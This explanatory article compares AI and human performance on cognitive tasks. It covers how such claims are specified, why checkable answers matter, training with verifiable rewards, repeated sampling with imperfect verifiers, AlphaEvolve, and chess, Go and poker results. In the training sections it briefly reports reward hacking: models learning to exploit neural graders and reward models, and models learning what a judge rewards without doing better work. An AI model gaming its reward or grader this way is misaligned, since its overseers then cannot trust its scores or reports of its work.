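# Cognitive tasks on which AI outperforms people, and why checkable answers matter to the comparison

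## What it means for a machine to beat people at a cognitive task

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people would otherwise do by thinking. Researchers have measured it against people since the field began in the 1950s. For decades, machines beat people only in narrow domains, such as arithmetic and board games. By late 2026, they also outperform most people, and often the best people, at competition mathematics, many scientific and professional exams, and a good deal of programming. Much of the newer progress comes from large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and respond with text, code or actions. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) says only that some systems have matched or passed human baselines "for particular types of task". A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same task under stated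 conditions.

Those types of task have something in common. Most have explicit rules, and answers that a person or a program can check.

A cognitive task usually means a non-physical one. The Google DeepMind paper "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) uses the term this way and includes tasks such as learning a new skill or recognising when to ask for help. Proving a theorem and diagnosing a patient from a case file also count, but cooking in a stranger's kitchen does not, because it takes a body.

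### Four things a claim has to name

The claim "AI beats people at law" is too vague to test, partly because it doesn't specify which people. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that the model scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam, which American lawyers take before they can practise. *Superhuman?*, a 2024 essay by Ethan Mollick on One Useful Thing, cites a reanalysis that put the model in the 69th percentile overall and the 48th percentile among those who pass. The last two figures differ only because the model is being compared with different groups of people.

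A claim of superiority therefore has four parts: the task, the people, the conditions and the measure.

The people might be the median adult, a trained expert, the best individual, or everyone who has ever tried. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticizes claims to beat "humans" for leaving the word unspecified and succeeding by "quietly choosing a favorable reference class". Even careful writers choose very different classes, mostly when defining artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system about as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, want a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For superintelligence, the stage beyond AGI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues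 (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, require a system to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. They fix the date because people keep acquiring better tools and, without a cut-off, could in theory match any machine by first building it and then using it.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing machines with the world's population. It gives each question a difficulty level of −log_B(*p*), where *p* is the share of that population that would answer it correctly and B is the base of the scale. If B is 10, a question that one person in a hundred can answer is at level 2, and one that one person in a thousand can answer is at level 3. Nobody has tested the world's population, so Romero and colleagues use a language model to extrapolate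 from the people who took the tests. The errors were low when they tried this on subgroups with known results, but those subgroups also consisted of people who had taken the tests.

The conditions of a comparison include time, tools and cost, and changing the time alone can reverse the result. On RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems from AI development, the best AI agents (models that work through many steps with software tools) scored about four times as high as human experts when each had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when each had 32 hours. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite these results to show that which side does better depends on the time allowed. The agents date from 2024 and newer ones are much stronger, so the scores are out of date, but similar reversals still occur between AI agents. *ScienceIDE*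 (2026) tracked fifteen agents on hour-long scientific tasks. At ten minutes, OpenAI's Astra had succeeded on 49.6% of them and Anthropic's Fable on 25.9%. Fable moved ahead at about 31 minutes and finished with 67.1% to Astra's 63.1%, but it cost $7.90 per task, compared with $3.56 for Astra.

Those ten-minute figures were taken partway through one-hour runs. An agent told it had only ten minutes might have worked differently, so the announced limit is part of the test conditions. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, gives good evidence for this. When the testers told Anthropic's Opus model that it had eight hours instead of four, its score on an aircraft design task rose by 14.3 points, even though most of the eight-hour runs ended within four hours.

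The tools available to people and machines matter as much. Margondai and colleagues discuss a study from Microsoft-affiliated researchers in which an AI system reached 80 to 85.5% accuracy on 304 unusually hard diagnostic cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists and could not use search engines or consult colleagues, so the study is a reasonable test of unaided diagnosis but a poor guide to how doctors perform at work. Burnell and colleagues propose giving people and machines the same instructions, response format and tools. Sometimes a machine should be compared with people who already have machine help. Morris and colleagues point out that a self-driving car should be compared with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the driver it would replace.

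The measure is the quantity on which the machine and people differ, such as the share of correct answers, the time taken, or how often a system succeeds when it repeats a task. Burnell and colleagues propose the percentage of sampled people whom the system outperforms, with speed as a separate figure. They considered a tougher standard, the best score in the sample, and noted that its uncertainty is hard to quantify. The best score depends on one person, and the next person recruited might score higher.

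Some published AI scores have no human score to compare them with. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 67.5% on the olympiad-style half of *FrontierScience* (2026), a set of expert-level science questions, and 77.1% when it used more computation. *FrontierScience* has not yet tested people on the questions, so we don't know whether 77.1% is above or below human performance. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capability, asks developers to state how many people took the test, how they were recruited, their qualifications and what resources they had, or to explain why there is no human comparison.

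### Percentile levels

Morris and colleagues offer a compact way to state the people and the measure together. Their scale starts at "Emerging", which means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person, and then rises by percentiles:

| Level | Performance on the task |
|---|---|
| Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
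| Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | better than 100% of humans |

The percentiles in that table are measured among skilled adults. For English writing, that means only adults who are literate and fluent in English, so a system that beats half of all adults may fall well short of Competent. The scale also applies task by task. Morris and colleagues rate the chess program Stockfish and the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold as Superhuman, each within a narrow domain.

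A percentile doesn't show the margin, though. A program slightly better than the best person and one a million times faster than anybody both score 100%. The scale also doesn't settle what its top word, "superhuman", means. Mollick calls a system superhuman if it beats most people, or most experts. It is more useful to reserve the word for a system that is better than every person, or better than everyone in a named reference group.

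### Three conditions for showing that a machine is better

A claim with all four parts is definite, but it may still be impossible to establish. Establishing it requires a task with explicit rules, checkable outcomes and evaluable outputs. A Sudoku puzzle has all three. Its rules fit in a sentence, later events can't change the result, and anyone can read a finished grid.

Explicit rules define in advance what counts as an attempt and what counts as success, but designing a house has no such rules. If an architect and a machine each submit a design, the client may realize only after seeing both that the light in the kitchen matters more than the cost. The client can prefer one of the designs, but neither side has won, because nobody agreed beforehand on what would count as winning.

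A checkable outcome is a fact that shows whether an answer was right and that someone can obtain without too much time, effort or money. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a new diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli", which takes seconds to propose but would take years to test for benefits in a general population. If a nutritionist and a language model each recommended a diet today, the model would be long obsolete by the time the health data arrived, and few people would care about the result.

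An output is evaluable if a judge can grade it. The diet is evaluable because anyone can read it, but a long proof may not be. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) contrast confirming a whole 50-page proof, which may be infeasible, with checking whether one disputed step follows from the step before. The proof contains everything needed to judge it, but it can't be graded if nobody can follow it. As a partial remedy, they suggest that rival models look for specific errors and people rule only on the errors alleged. A confirmed error shows that the answer is wrong, but an answer with no confirmed errors may still contain some that the models missed.

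When a condition fails, the question stays open, and we can't conclude that people are better. Margondai and colleagues find that AI has overtaken expert baselines on "bounded, well-specified, evaluable" tasks, which are also the tasks where overtaking is easiest to demonstrate. Some of the pattern must therefore come from which tasks researchers are able to test.

A verifier is a procedure that decides whether an answer is right, and a task with explicit rules is verifiable if a verifier can judge its answers reliably with acceptable effort. Wei calls the gap between the difficulty of solving a task and the difficulty of checking an answer the asymmetry of verification. The gap is large for Sudoku, since solving a hard grid can take an hour, while checking it only requires confirming that the printed clues are unchanged and that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit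 once. There is almost no gap for adding two 900-digit numbers, because the natural way to check the sum is to do the addition again. For a diet, the asymmetry is reversed, because checking whether it works is harder than proposing it.

A machine can be shown to outperform people even when checking an answer is no easier than finding it. Nobody doubts that computers beat people at adding 900-digit numbers, because another machine can redo the sum with very little computation. A fair comparison depends on the total work needed to check the answer.

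### Well-defined and ill-structured problems

The idea of sorting problems by whether their answers can be tested is as old as AI research. John McCarthy's *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines* (1956) calls a problem well-defined if there is a test that confirms any correct solution in a finite number of steps. Given a wrong solution, the test may reject it or run forever. The same definition appears in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, the document that gave the field its name.

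McCarthy then restated problem-solving as running a function backwards. A computation *f* tests each candidate *n*, and solving the problem means finding an *n* for which *f*(*n*) equals the desired result *r*. For Sudoku, *f* checks a grid and *r* is "valid". Trying every candidate always finds a solution if one exists, provided the computations are interleaved so that one that runs forever cannot block the rest. This method is hopelessly slow, and McCarthy compared it to seeking a proof by "checking in some order all possible English essays". If there is no solution, the search never ends.

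He did not think that the definition covered everything worth doing. A problem, such as designing a house, is not well-defined if some answers are more satisfactory than others but there is no way to decide in reasonable time whether a given answer could be improved. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, made a stronger claim about social policy problems, which they called "wicked". They argued that these problems resist definitive description and that there is no objective definition of equity against which to test a solution.

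In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Herbert Simon (1973) doubted that there was a sharp boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems. He listed six conditions for a well-structured problem. The first is McCarthy's test, with a mechanical process for applying it. The next three require that the solver can represent the states of the problem, the moves between them and any knowledge it may acquire. The fifth requires that, if a solution acts on the outside world, the solver's model reflects the laws of nature with complete accuracy, a condition the diet example fails. The last requires that all this take only a practical amount of computation. McCarthy's definition had no such limit, so a test that ran for a billion years would have satisfied it.

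Even chess falls short of this standard. The best move exists in principle, but no player can compute it, so a program maximises an approximate score that is meant to track winning. Simon concluded that most problems in the world are ill structured and become well structured only as someone prepares them for a solver.

People make a task checkable by preparing a way to grade it in advance. An examiner writes an answer key, or a programmer writes test cases, and any number of answers can then be graded with little effort. The checkable version can leave out part of the original task. "Design a house under this budget that passes the building code" is much easier to check than "design a good house", and a machine might beat people at the first task without being a better architect. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to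 measure.

### How far to trust a verifier

Verifiers differ in how often they accept a wrong or inadequate answer, called a false positive. The list below ranks them from most to least trustworthy.

| Verifier | What it settles | How a false positive arises |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | every step follows from stated axioms | the formal statement differs from the question people meant |
| Result of a game | who won under the rules | too few games, or unequal conditions |
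| Answer key | the answer matches a stored one | errors in the key, lucky guesses, memorised questions |
| Executed tests | a program behaves correctly on the cases tried | faults in cases that nobody tried |
| Expert judgement | a qualified person approves of the work | missed errors, differences of taste |
| Later outcome | what in fact happened | luck, or some other cause |

Formal proof gives the firmest results because a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, checks every step mechanically. *Mathematics and Coding are Universal AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes how a small core program accepts or rejects each proof, which gives a single machine-checkable answer to whether the proof is correct relative to the library and axioms. People still have to check that the theorem entered into the computer is the one they meant to prove. A game result is nearly as firm, but one game is a small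 sample of a player's strength.

The checks ranked below that have more documented failures. Margondai and colleagues report that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, have errors in their answer keys. On SWE-bench, which scores repairs to real software by running tests, they cite estimates that weak tests and leaked solutions inflated success rates severalfold. They also note limited agreement among the professionals who graded GDPval, a comparison of AI and human work products. Later outcomes rank last because a single outcome is weak evidence. A person on the bison diet may stay healthy for unrelated reasons, and separating the diet's effect from other causes takes many people and many years.

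*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a different order. It labels compilation and software tests "deterministic" but reserves "gold standard" for human review in high-stakes decisions. A deterministic check returns the same verdict every time, even when it tests the wrong thing, and an expert reader is more likely to notice that problem. The verifiers near the top of the list give dependable answers to narrow questions, while those near the bottom bear more directly on what people wanted to know, such as whether the patient recovered or the forecast came true. Comparisons that rely on the latter need more cases and more time.

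When a task's answers can be checked reliably, researchers can tell whether people or machines did better. Developers can also train a model by rewarding answers that pass the check, which helps it outperform people. Measuring superior performance is separate from producing it, since machines may still do poorly on a task that is easy to score and may excel at one that nobody can yet measure.

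## Why machines get ahead on tasks whose answers can be checked

In 2025 Wei turned the asymmetry of verification into a prediction called "verifier's law". The easier a task's answers are to check, the prediction runs, the easier it is to train AI to do the task, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. Five properties make a task easy to check in this sense:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on which solutions are good.
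2. Speed: checking an answer takes seconds.
3. Scale: many answers can go through the check at once.
4. Low noise: the verdict closely follows the real quality of the answer.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank answers from worse to better.

Sudoku has the first four properties, and a programmer could add the fifth by counting how many rows, columns and boxes are correct. The bison-and-broccoli diet takes too long to check, and the results are too noisy.

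"Law" is a strong word for this. Nobody has measured verifiability or ease of training on a numerical scale, so the claim that one is "proportional" to the other can't be literal. The word "solvable" also makes the prediction hard to refute, because if AI never manages some checkable task, a defender can say that the task wasn't solvable. The reasoning behind the law is more useful. When answers are easy to check reliably, developers can use the results to train a model, and the finished model can then produce many answers and keep one that passes.

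### Training on checked answers

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a verifier gives the reward, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. By this stage the model has already learned from a large amount of text, so it can at least attempt most problems.

Suppose a training problem is to find the remainder when 7^100 is divided by 13. The stored answer is 9. The model writes eight attempts, which differ because it chooses its words partly at random. A program compares each final answer with the stored one, and two match. Those two get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0, so the mean reward is 0.25. The training program subtracts this mean from each reward, leaving +0.75 for each accepted attempt and −0.25 for each rejected one. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make the text of the accepted attempts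 more likely and the text of the rejected ones less likely.

Subtracting the mean gives rare successes more weight. If six of the eight attempts had been right, each of the six would have earned only +0.25. The most common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. When *k* of *G* attempts are right, the standard deviation is √(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G*, or about 0.43 in the example, so GRPO turns +0.75 and −0.25 into +1.73 and −0.58. A variant, Dr. GRPO, skips this division. With either method, the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that are all right or all wrong, because every reward then equals the mean (Bay and Yearick, 2026, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*).

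Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is seriously limited on hard problems because a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. A model that succeeds on 5% of its attempts will fail eight times in a row about 66% of the time, and one that succeeds on 0.1% will do so about 99% of the time. Bay and Yearick calculate that across Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates, 44% of groups of eight attempts would either all fail or all succeed, and the model would learn nothing from them. RLVR works best on problems that the model already solves occasionally.

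*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a base model, one that had so far only learned from text, without giving it worked solutions to imitate. The company rewarded the model only for correct final answers and for keeping to a set format. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. Each training step used 32 problems with 16 attempts at each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million graded attempts. People learn from answer keys too, but no student makes that many attempts, which is probably the main reason a quick way to check answers helps machines more than people.

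DeepSeek graded the mathematics and code with fixed rules rather than neural networks because it had found that models learn to exploit neural graders during long training runs.

### New ability or better reliability

A jump from 15.6% to 77.9% could reflect a new ability or more reliable use of one the model already had. To find out, researchers let the base model try each problem many times and measure pass@*k*, the share of problems on which at least one of *k* attempts is right.

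Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) solve more problems than their base models when each gets one try, but fewer when each gets many. On the Minerva maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 tries than its trained version did. Training had made correct answers more frequent but had somewhat narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports a similar trade-off, with standard training losing 6.3% of the problems that the base model could solve and gaining 5.4% new ones.

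With enough tries, a base model might guess some of the answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) raises this objection and counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. On that measure, RLVR helps at every value of *k*. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this problem and read the reasoning on the hardest questions that the base model solved in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. On 24 of the 25 questions, at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. The sample is small, but they found the same pattern in programming, where guessing a program that passes all the tests is nearly impossible.

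*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) makes a broader comparison, testing 20 released models against the models they started from on maths and physics. Part of each gain comes from finishing an answer before the length limit, and part from being right more often once finished. The rest is the gain on problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight tries, minus the loss on problems that the trained model got wrong in all eight. This net gain was never more than 2.1 percentage points. Yang then checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and confirmed just 3.5% of these wins.

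*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) tracks one small model through 13 stages of training. The model's first-try accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, although before training it could already solve 94.5% of the problems within 256 tries. That share also rose, to 96.9%, so training doesn't always narrow the range of problems a model can solve.

RLVR clearly does add something in some cases. For *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) wrote programming puzzles in an invented language that no model could have seen. On one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters failed every problem in 128 tries. Ordinary RLVR produced no improvement, as expected from the arithmetic above when every attempt fails. So Sun and colleagues first gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. When they switched back to all-or-nothing rewards,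 the rate of complete solutions was still below 1%, and it stayed there for about 450 steps. It then rose sharply, and the trained model eventually solved the whole family.

Training on chains of linked problems has also extended what models can do. In *h1* (2025), a model trained on progressively longer chains beat its predecessor on chains longer than those it had trained on, even when both had 128 tries. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of joined problems reached 69% accuracy on chains of three, compared with 40% after training on single problems.

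Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, suggests an explanation for these results: the effect of training depends on whether the model ever produces a complete solution and whether it can carry out each step separately. If it can do both, training mostly makes existing successes more frequent. If it can carry out the steps but doesn't combine them, training can teach it to, but only once there are a few complete solutions to reward. If it lacks some of the steps, it probably needs to learn those from examples first. In Qu's experiments on three small models, some versions that had mastered every step still failed to improve until they received a modest amount of direct teaching on combinations.

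Training therefore seems usually to make models more reliable and only occasionally to give them new abilities, at least in experiments on models of up to 32 billion parameters, which are far smaller than the current leading models. This distinction matters less in a contest with people, because a contestant submits only one answer. A model that finds the solution once in 256 tries will lose to a good student, but the same model may win after training, even if it has learned nothing new.

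### Many tries and one verifier

A verifier is just as useful after training. If a model solves a problem on 5% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%. A perfect verifier would identify any attempt that succeeded.

Now suppose that the verifier accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts all 500 right answers and 95 of the 9,500 wrong ones, so about 84% of the accepted answers are right. On a harder problem, where the model succeeds only 0.1% of the time, the same verifier accepts ten right answers and about 100 wrong ones, so only about 9% of the accepted answers are right.

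Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula for a system that makes *N* attempts and submits a random one of those accepted. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is right, τ the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. An attempt passes with probability *s* = τ*p* + *f*(1 − *p*), and the submitted answer is right with probability

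(τ*p*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*).

More attempts bring the second factor closer to 1 but leave the first unchanged. The first factor, the share of accepted answers that are right, is a ceiling that no amount of computation can raise. With τ = 1, the formula gives these chances of submitting a right answer:

| Success rate per try | Verifier | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
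| 5% | perfect | 99.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | accepts 1% of wrong answers | 83.9% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| 0.1% | perfect | 9.5% | 63.2% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | accepts 1% of wrong answers | 6.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |

These figures are for a single problem with a known success rate, and they are much too optimistic when applied to an average over many problems. The model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH set on 27% of its attempts, on average. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them within ten tries. Iyengar reports that it actually solves 61%, because it almost never gets 44 of the 128 problems right. Different checkers also tend to make the same errors. On a related set, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges, so a second or third judge often repeats the first one's mistake.

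*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of scarcity in practice. Human experts re-examined maths solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted. They rejected 28% of the solutions to problems where two attempts had been enough to get one accepted, and 49% where it had taken five to eight. In training, each of the rejected solutions would earn a positive reward.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) shows how quickly the benefit of choosing among many answers shrinks as the verifier gets worse. A small model answered 20.9% of school maths problems correctly on one try. Using a perfect verifier to pick from 32 tries raised this to 77.2%. When the experimenters reversed 10% of the verdicts at random, the score fell to 53.1%, and with 30% reversed it fell to 28.7%. With a verifier that checked only an answer's format, the score was 21.3%, hardly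 better than with no verifier.

This ceiling doesn't apply to formal proof, because a proof assistant rejects invalid proofs and a model can keep trying. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) that it does apply to software tests. Most fields have no sound verifier, according to *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), so a system must choose by some other rule, such as taking its most common answer. On the MATH problems, Iyengar found that this kind of vote was right about 43% of the time, even though the samples included a correct answer for 98% of the problems. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early paper on repeated sampling, found many problems on which the right answer appears among 10,000 samples, but too rarely to win a vote.

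### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, guesses in a more organised way. Wei calls it "a very clever instantiation of guess-and-check". A person gives it instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores other programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how the system then takes earlier programs from a database and passes them to language models, which propose changes. It runs the changed programs, scores them with the evaluator, adds the best correct ones to the database and repeats the cycle. It also keeps some variety among the stored programs, which stops the search from settling too early on one idea.

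AlphaEvolve has worked on finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1. A program can easily check an arrangement by confirming that the small hexagons don't overlap and that all of them lie inside the large one. The size of the large hexagon is the score, so a slightly tighter packing counts as progress. Continuous reward, the last property on Wei's list, helps here because AlphaEvolve can start its next guess from a near miss, whereas independent tries gain nothing from one. Machine learning researchers normally worry about a system that does well only on the cases it practised on, but here they want to solve only one case, so the winning program doesn't have to be any good at other problems.

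In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve mostly evolved programs that search for a solution. The language model, which takes a lot of computing power to run, designs a search method, and ordinary computers then run that method using less. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports that four mathematicians, including Terence Tao, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve rediscovered most of the best constructions known and improved on several. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that algorithms optimised by the system now run in critical parts of Google's infrastructure.

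People do much of the work before any of this can start. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Simon thought ill-structured problems need this kind of preparation.

### When checking is no easier than solving

For many tasks, checking an answer takes about as much work as producing it. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) gives two examples. To be sure that a translation is right, you more or less have to translate the passage yourself. If a model has to find one number in an irregular table in each of a million PDF files, checking each answer means opening the file and finding the number. Developers often add a second model to check the first, but if checking is as hard as solving, there is little reason to trust the second model more.

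Checking an answer can even be harder than producing one. It is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, such as one that only prints the number 9. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Multiplying two large prime numbers is also easy, but someone who sees only the product may have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors, and nobody knows a fast way to factor such numbers on an ordinary computer.

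A checker can make an answer easier to verify by asking for evidence along with it. If someone claims that a number is the product of two primes and supplies them, the check takes one multiplication and two quick tests that the factors are prime. If a program comes without a clear argument that it stops, the checker can send it back and ask for a simpler one. This works well when the solver can supply the evidence, but less well when the claim is that something is absent. A programmer can confirm a security hole once somebody points it out, but there is nothing comparable to point to when a program has none.

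Computer scientists have a precise version of the question, known as P versus NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class in which every "yes" has evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, deciding whether a Sudoku grid of any size has a solution is in NP, because a completed grid is such evidence. Every problem in P is also in NP, but whether the reverse is true remains an open question.

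Verifier's law doesn't depend on whether P equals NP, because that question is about the hardest cases as problems grow without limit. A model only has to do better than people on the cases that come up in practice, and it can do that even if some checkable problems have no fast general solution.

A task can also be checkable at one time and not at another. *Rethinking Verifiability* points out that, without the answer key, an AIME answer is very hard to check except by solving the problem again. RLVR needs the key only during training, so a model can practise on old contest problems and then do well on a new one, even though it can't check its answer. Search, however, needs a way to check answers while it runs. AlphaEvolve's problems suit search because a program can score any proposal, even though nobody knows the best answer.

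### Trainable or merely measurable

Wei's evidence for the law is that most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed are easy to check, and AI has solved most of them. But Wei also says it would be hard for a benchmark without the first four properties to become popular. That weakens the evidence considerably, because AI's recorded successes would then be mostly on checkable tasks whether or not checkability helped produce them. The same selection affects discovery systems such as AlphaEvolve. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) notes that they can work only in fields that have evaluators, and that clinical medicine, ecology and social science often lack cheap and clear ones.

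To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change how well a model can train on a task without changing how well they can measure the result. They could choose a task with a trustworthy but expensive measure, such as a panel of experts, save that measure for the final test, and train copies of one model with cheaper checks of varying quality. If checkability helps training, the copies with better checks should do better on the final test. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* has a design of this kind, in which the experimenters corrupt one verifier, use it both to train a model and to pick answers, and judge both uses against the same true answers. Researchers could also pay for careful contests between people and machines on tasks that are hard to check. If the machines' lead were just as large there, selection would explain most of the pattern.

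Sun and colleagues' experiments with invented puzzles are good evidence that trainability has an effect of its own. They started from the same model each time, and the puzzles were equally easy to score throughout. Changing only the training reward raised the success rate from zero to 100%. So a model can fail at a perfectly measurable task until somebody finds a reward it can learn from. It is still unknown how much of AI's overall lead on checkable tasks comes from trainability and how much comes from selection.

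### Gains on tasks without a verifier

Practice on checkable tasks also makes models better at some other tasks. The more widely these gains carry over, the less it matters whether a particular task has a verifier. The models in Yang's comparison trained on competition maths, with little or no physics in most cases. Sixteen of them started from models that already finished nearly all their answers within the length limit, and all sixteen became more reliable on physics, by 3.2 percentage points on average. But physics problems also have definite answers, so this is transfer from one checkable subject to another. Sun and colleagues found that transfer was limited even within programming. Their trained models handled harder versions of familiar problems and new combinations of them, but did poorly on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

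One stage of DeepSeek's reasoning training helped less on tasks that are hard to check. It raised the AIME score from 59.0% to 74.0%, but the score on AlpacaEval, which is meant to reflect what users prefer, rose only from 50.1% to 55.8%, and the score on Arena-Hard, a similar test, fell from 77.0% to 73.2%. The large gains on these two preference tests came from other kinds of training. A version trained on thousands of conversational examples scored 50.1% on AlpacaEval and 77.0% on Arena-Hard, compared with 24.7% and 53.6% for the version trained by RLVR alone. In the final stage DeepSeek added a reward model, which is trained to predict which answers people would like, and AlpacaEval rose from 62.1% to 87.6% and Arena-Hard from 75.6% to 92.3%. Some of that last gain may be training for the test, since DeepSeek had created the reward model's examples with prompts in the Arena-Hard format.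 Guo and colleagues used the preference rewards only for the last 400 steps because longer use can lead the model to exploit the reward model. They name writing as a task for which nobody has a dependable reward.

Developers also try to build a verifier for such tasks by writing a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and having a language model score each attempt against it. This is fast, works at scale and gives graded scores. But the scores are noisy, because the model may misjudge an attempt and the rubric may leave out something important.

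Graded scores can be a problem when training divides them by their standard deviation. The division makes scores of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 look as far apart as scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, so the model learns as much from a trivial difference as from a large one. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), which uses graded rewards for open-ended requests, got faster improvement and higher peak scores by subtracting the mean without dividing. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, drops the division for a similar reason when it trains a search agent on a judge's noisy scores. Over 40 steps, the agent's pass rate on 200 prompts not used in training rose along with its training scores, so at least some of what it learned applied to new prompts. But a model can learn what a judge rewards without doing better work, and neither experiment shows that people who had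 never seen the scoring criteria would prefer the new answers.

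## Games, programming contests and mathematics olympiads

A model trained against one judge may learn only how to score well with that judge. A live contest makes this much harder because the organisers choose the problems and the scoring. Contestants first see the problems when the clock starts, so nobody can have memorised the answers. Everyone has the same number of hours. A computer program often scores the work, and any human judges have no reason to favour either side. The human opponents are also unusually good. Many have practised for years, they badly want to win, and some compete for money, whereas the volunteers who supply the human score for an ordinary benchmark may have little reason to try hard.

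### Chess, Go and poker

Games test players on unseen problems, since any move can lead to a position that neither side has met before. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ over six games. A win is worth a point and a draw half a point, so the match would have been tied if Deep Blue had drawn one of the games it won. Chess programs have since improved so much that nobody needs a match to show that they play better than the best people.

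The size of their lead comes from Elo ratings, which chess federations use to predict results. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score per game is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Two chess players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. The best human players are rated around 2,840, and the strongest programs, such as Stockfish, are rated around 3,640 on the lists that rate chess programs. Under the Elo formula, a gap of 800 points gives the person an expected score of 1/101, or about 1%. That is one point in 101 games, for instance from two draws and 99 losses.

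The rating gap is approximate because programs earn their ratings almost entirely against other programs and people earn theirs against people, so the two scales may differ. But even if the true gap were 600 points, the person's expected score would be only about 3%.

Computers took longer to beat the best players at Go, partly because a player has far more moves to choose from and it is hard to tell who is ahead. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, by four games to one in 2016. The next year it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, by three games to none.

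A handful of games would prove little in poker, because a good player's average gain per hand is much smaller than the swings caused by luck. Suppose that a player's true advantage is 0.05 big blinds per hand (the big blind is a forced bet that sets the scale of the game) and that the result of a single hand has a standard deviation of 10 big blinds. After *n* hands, the average result has a standard error of 10/√*n*. After 10,000 hands, the standard error is 0.1, twice the advantage, so the better player could easily be losing. The advantage reaches two standard errors only after 160,000 hands.

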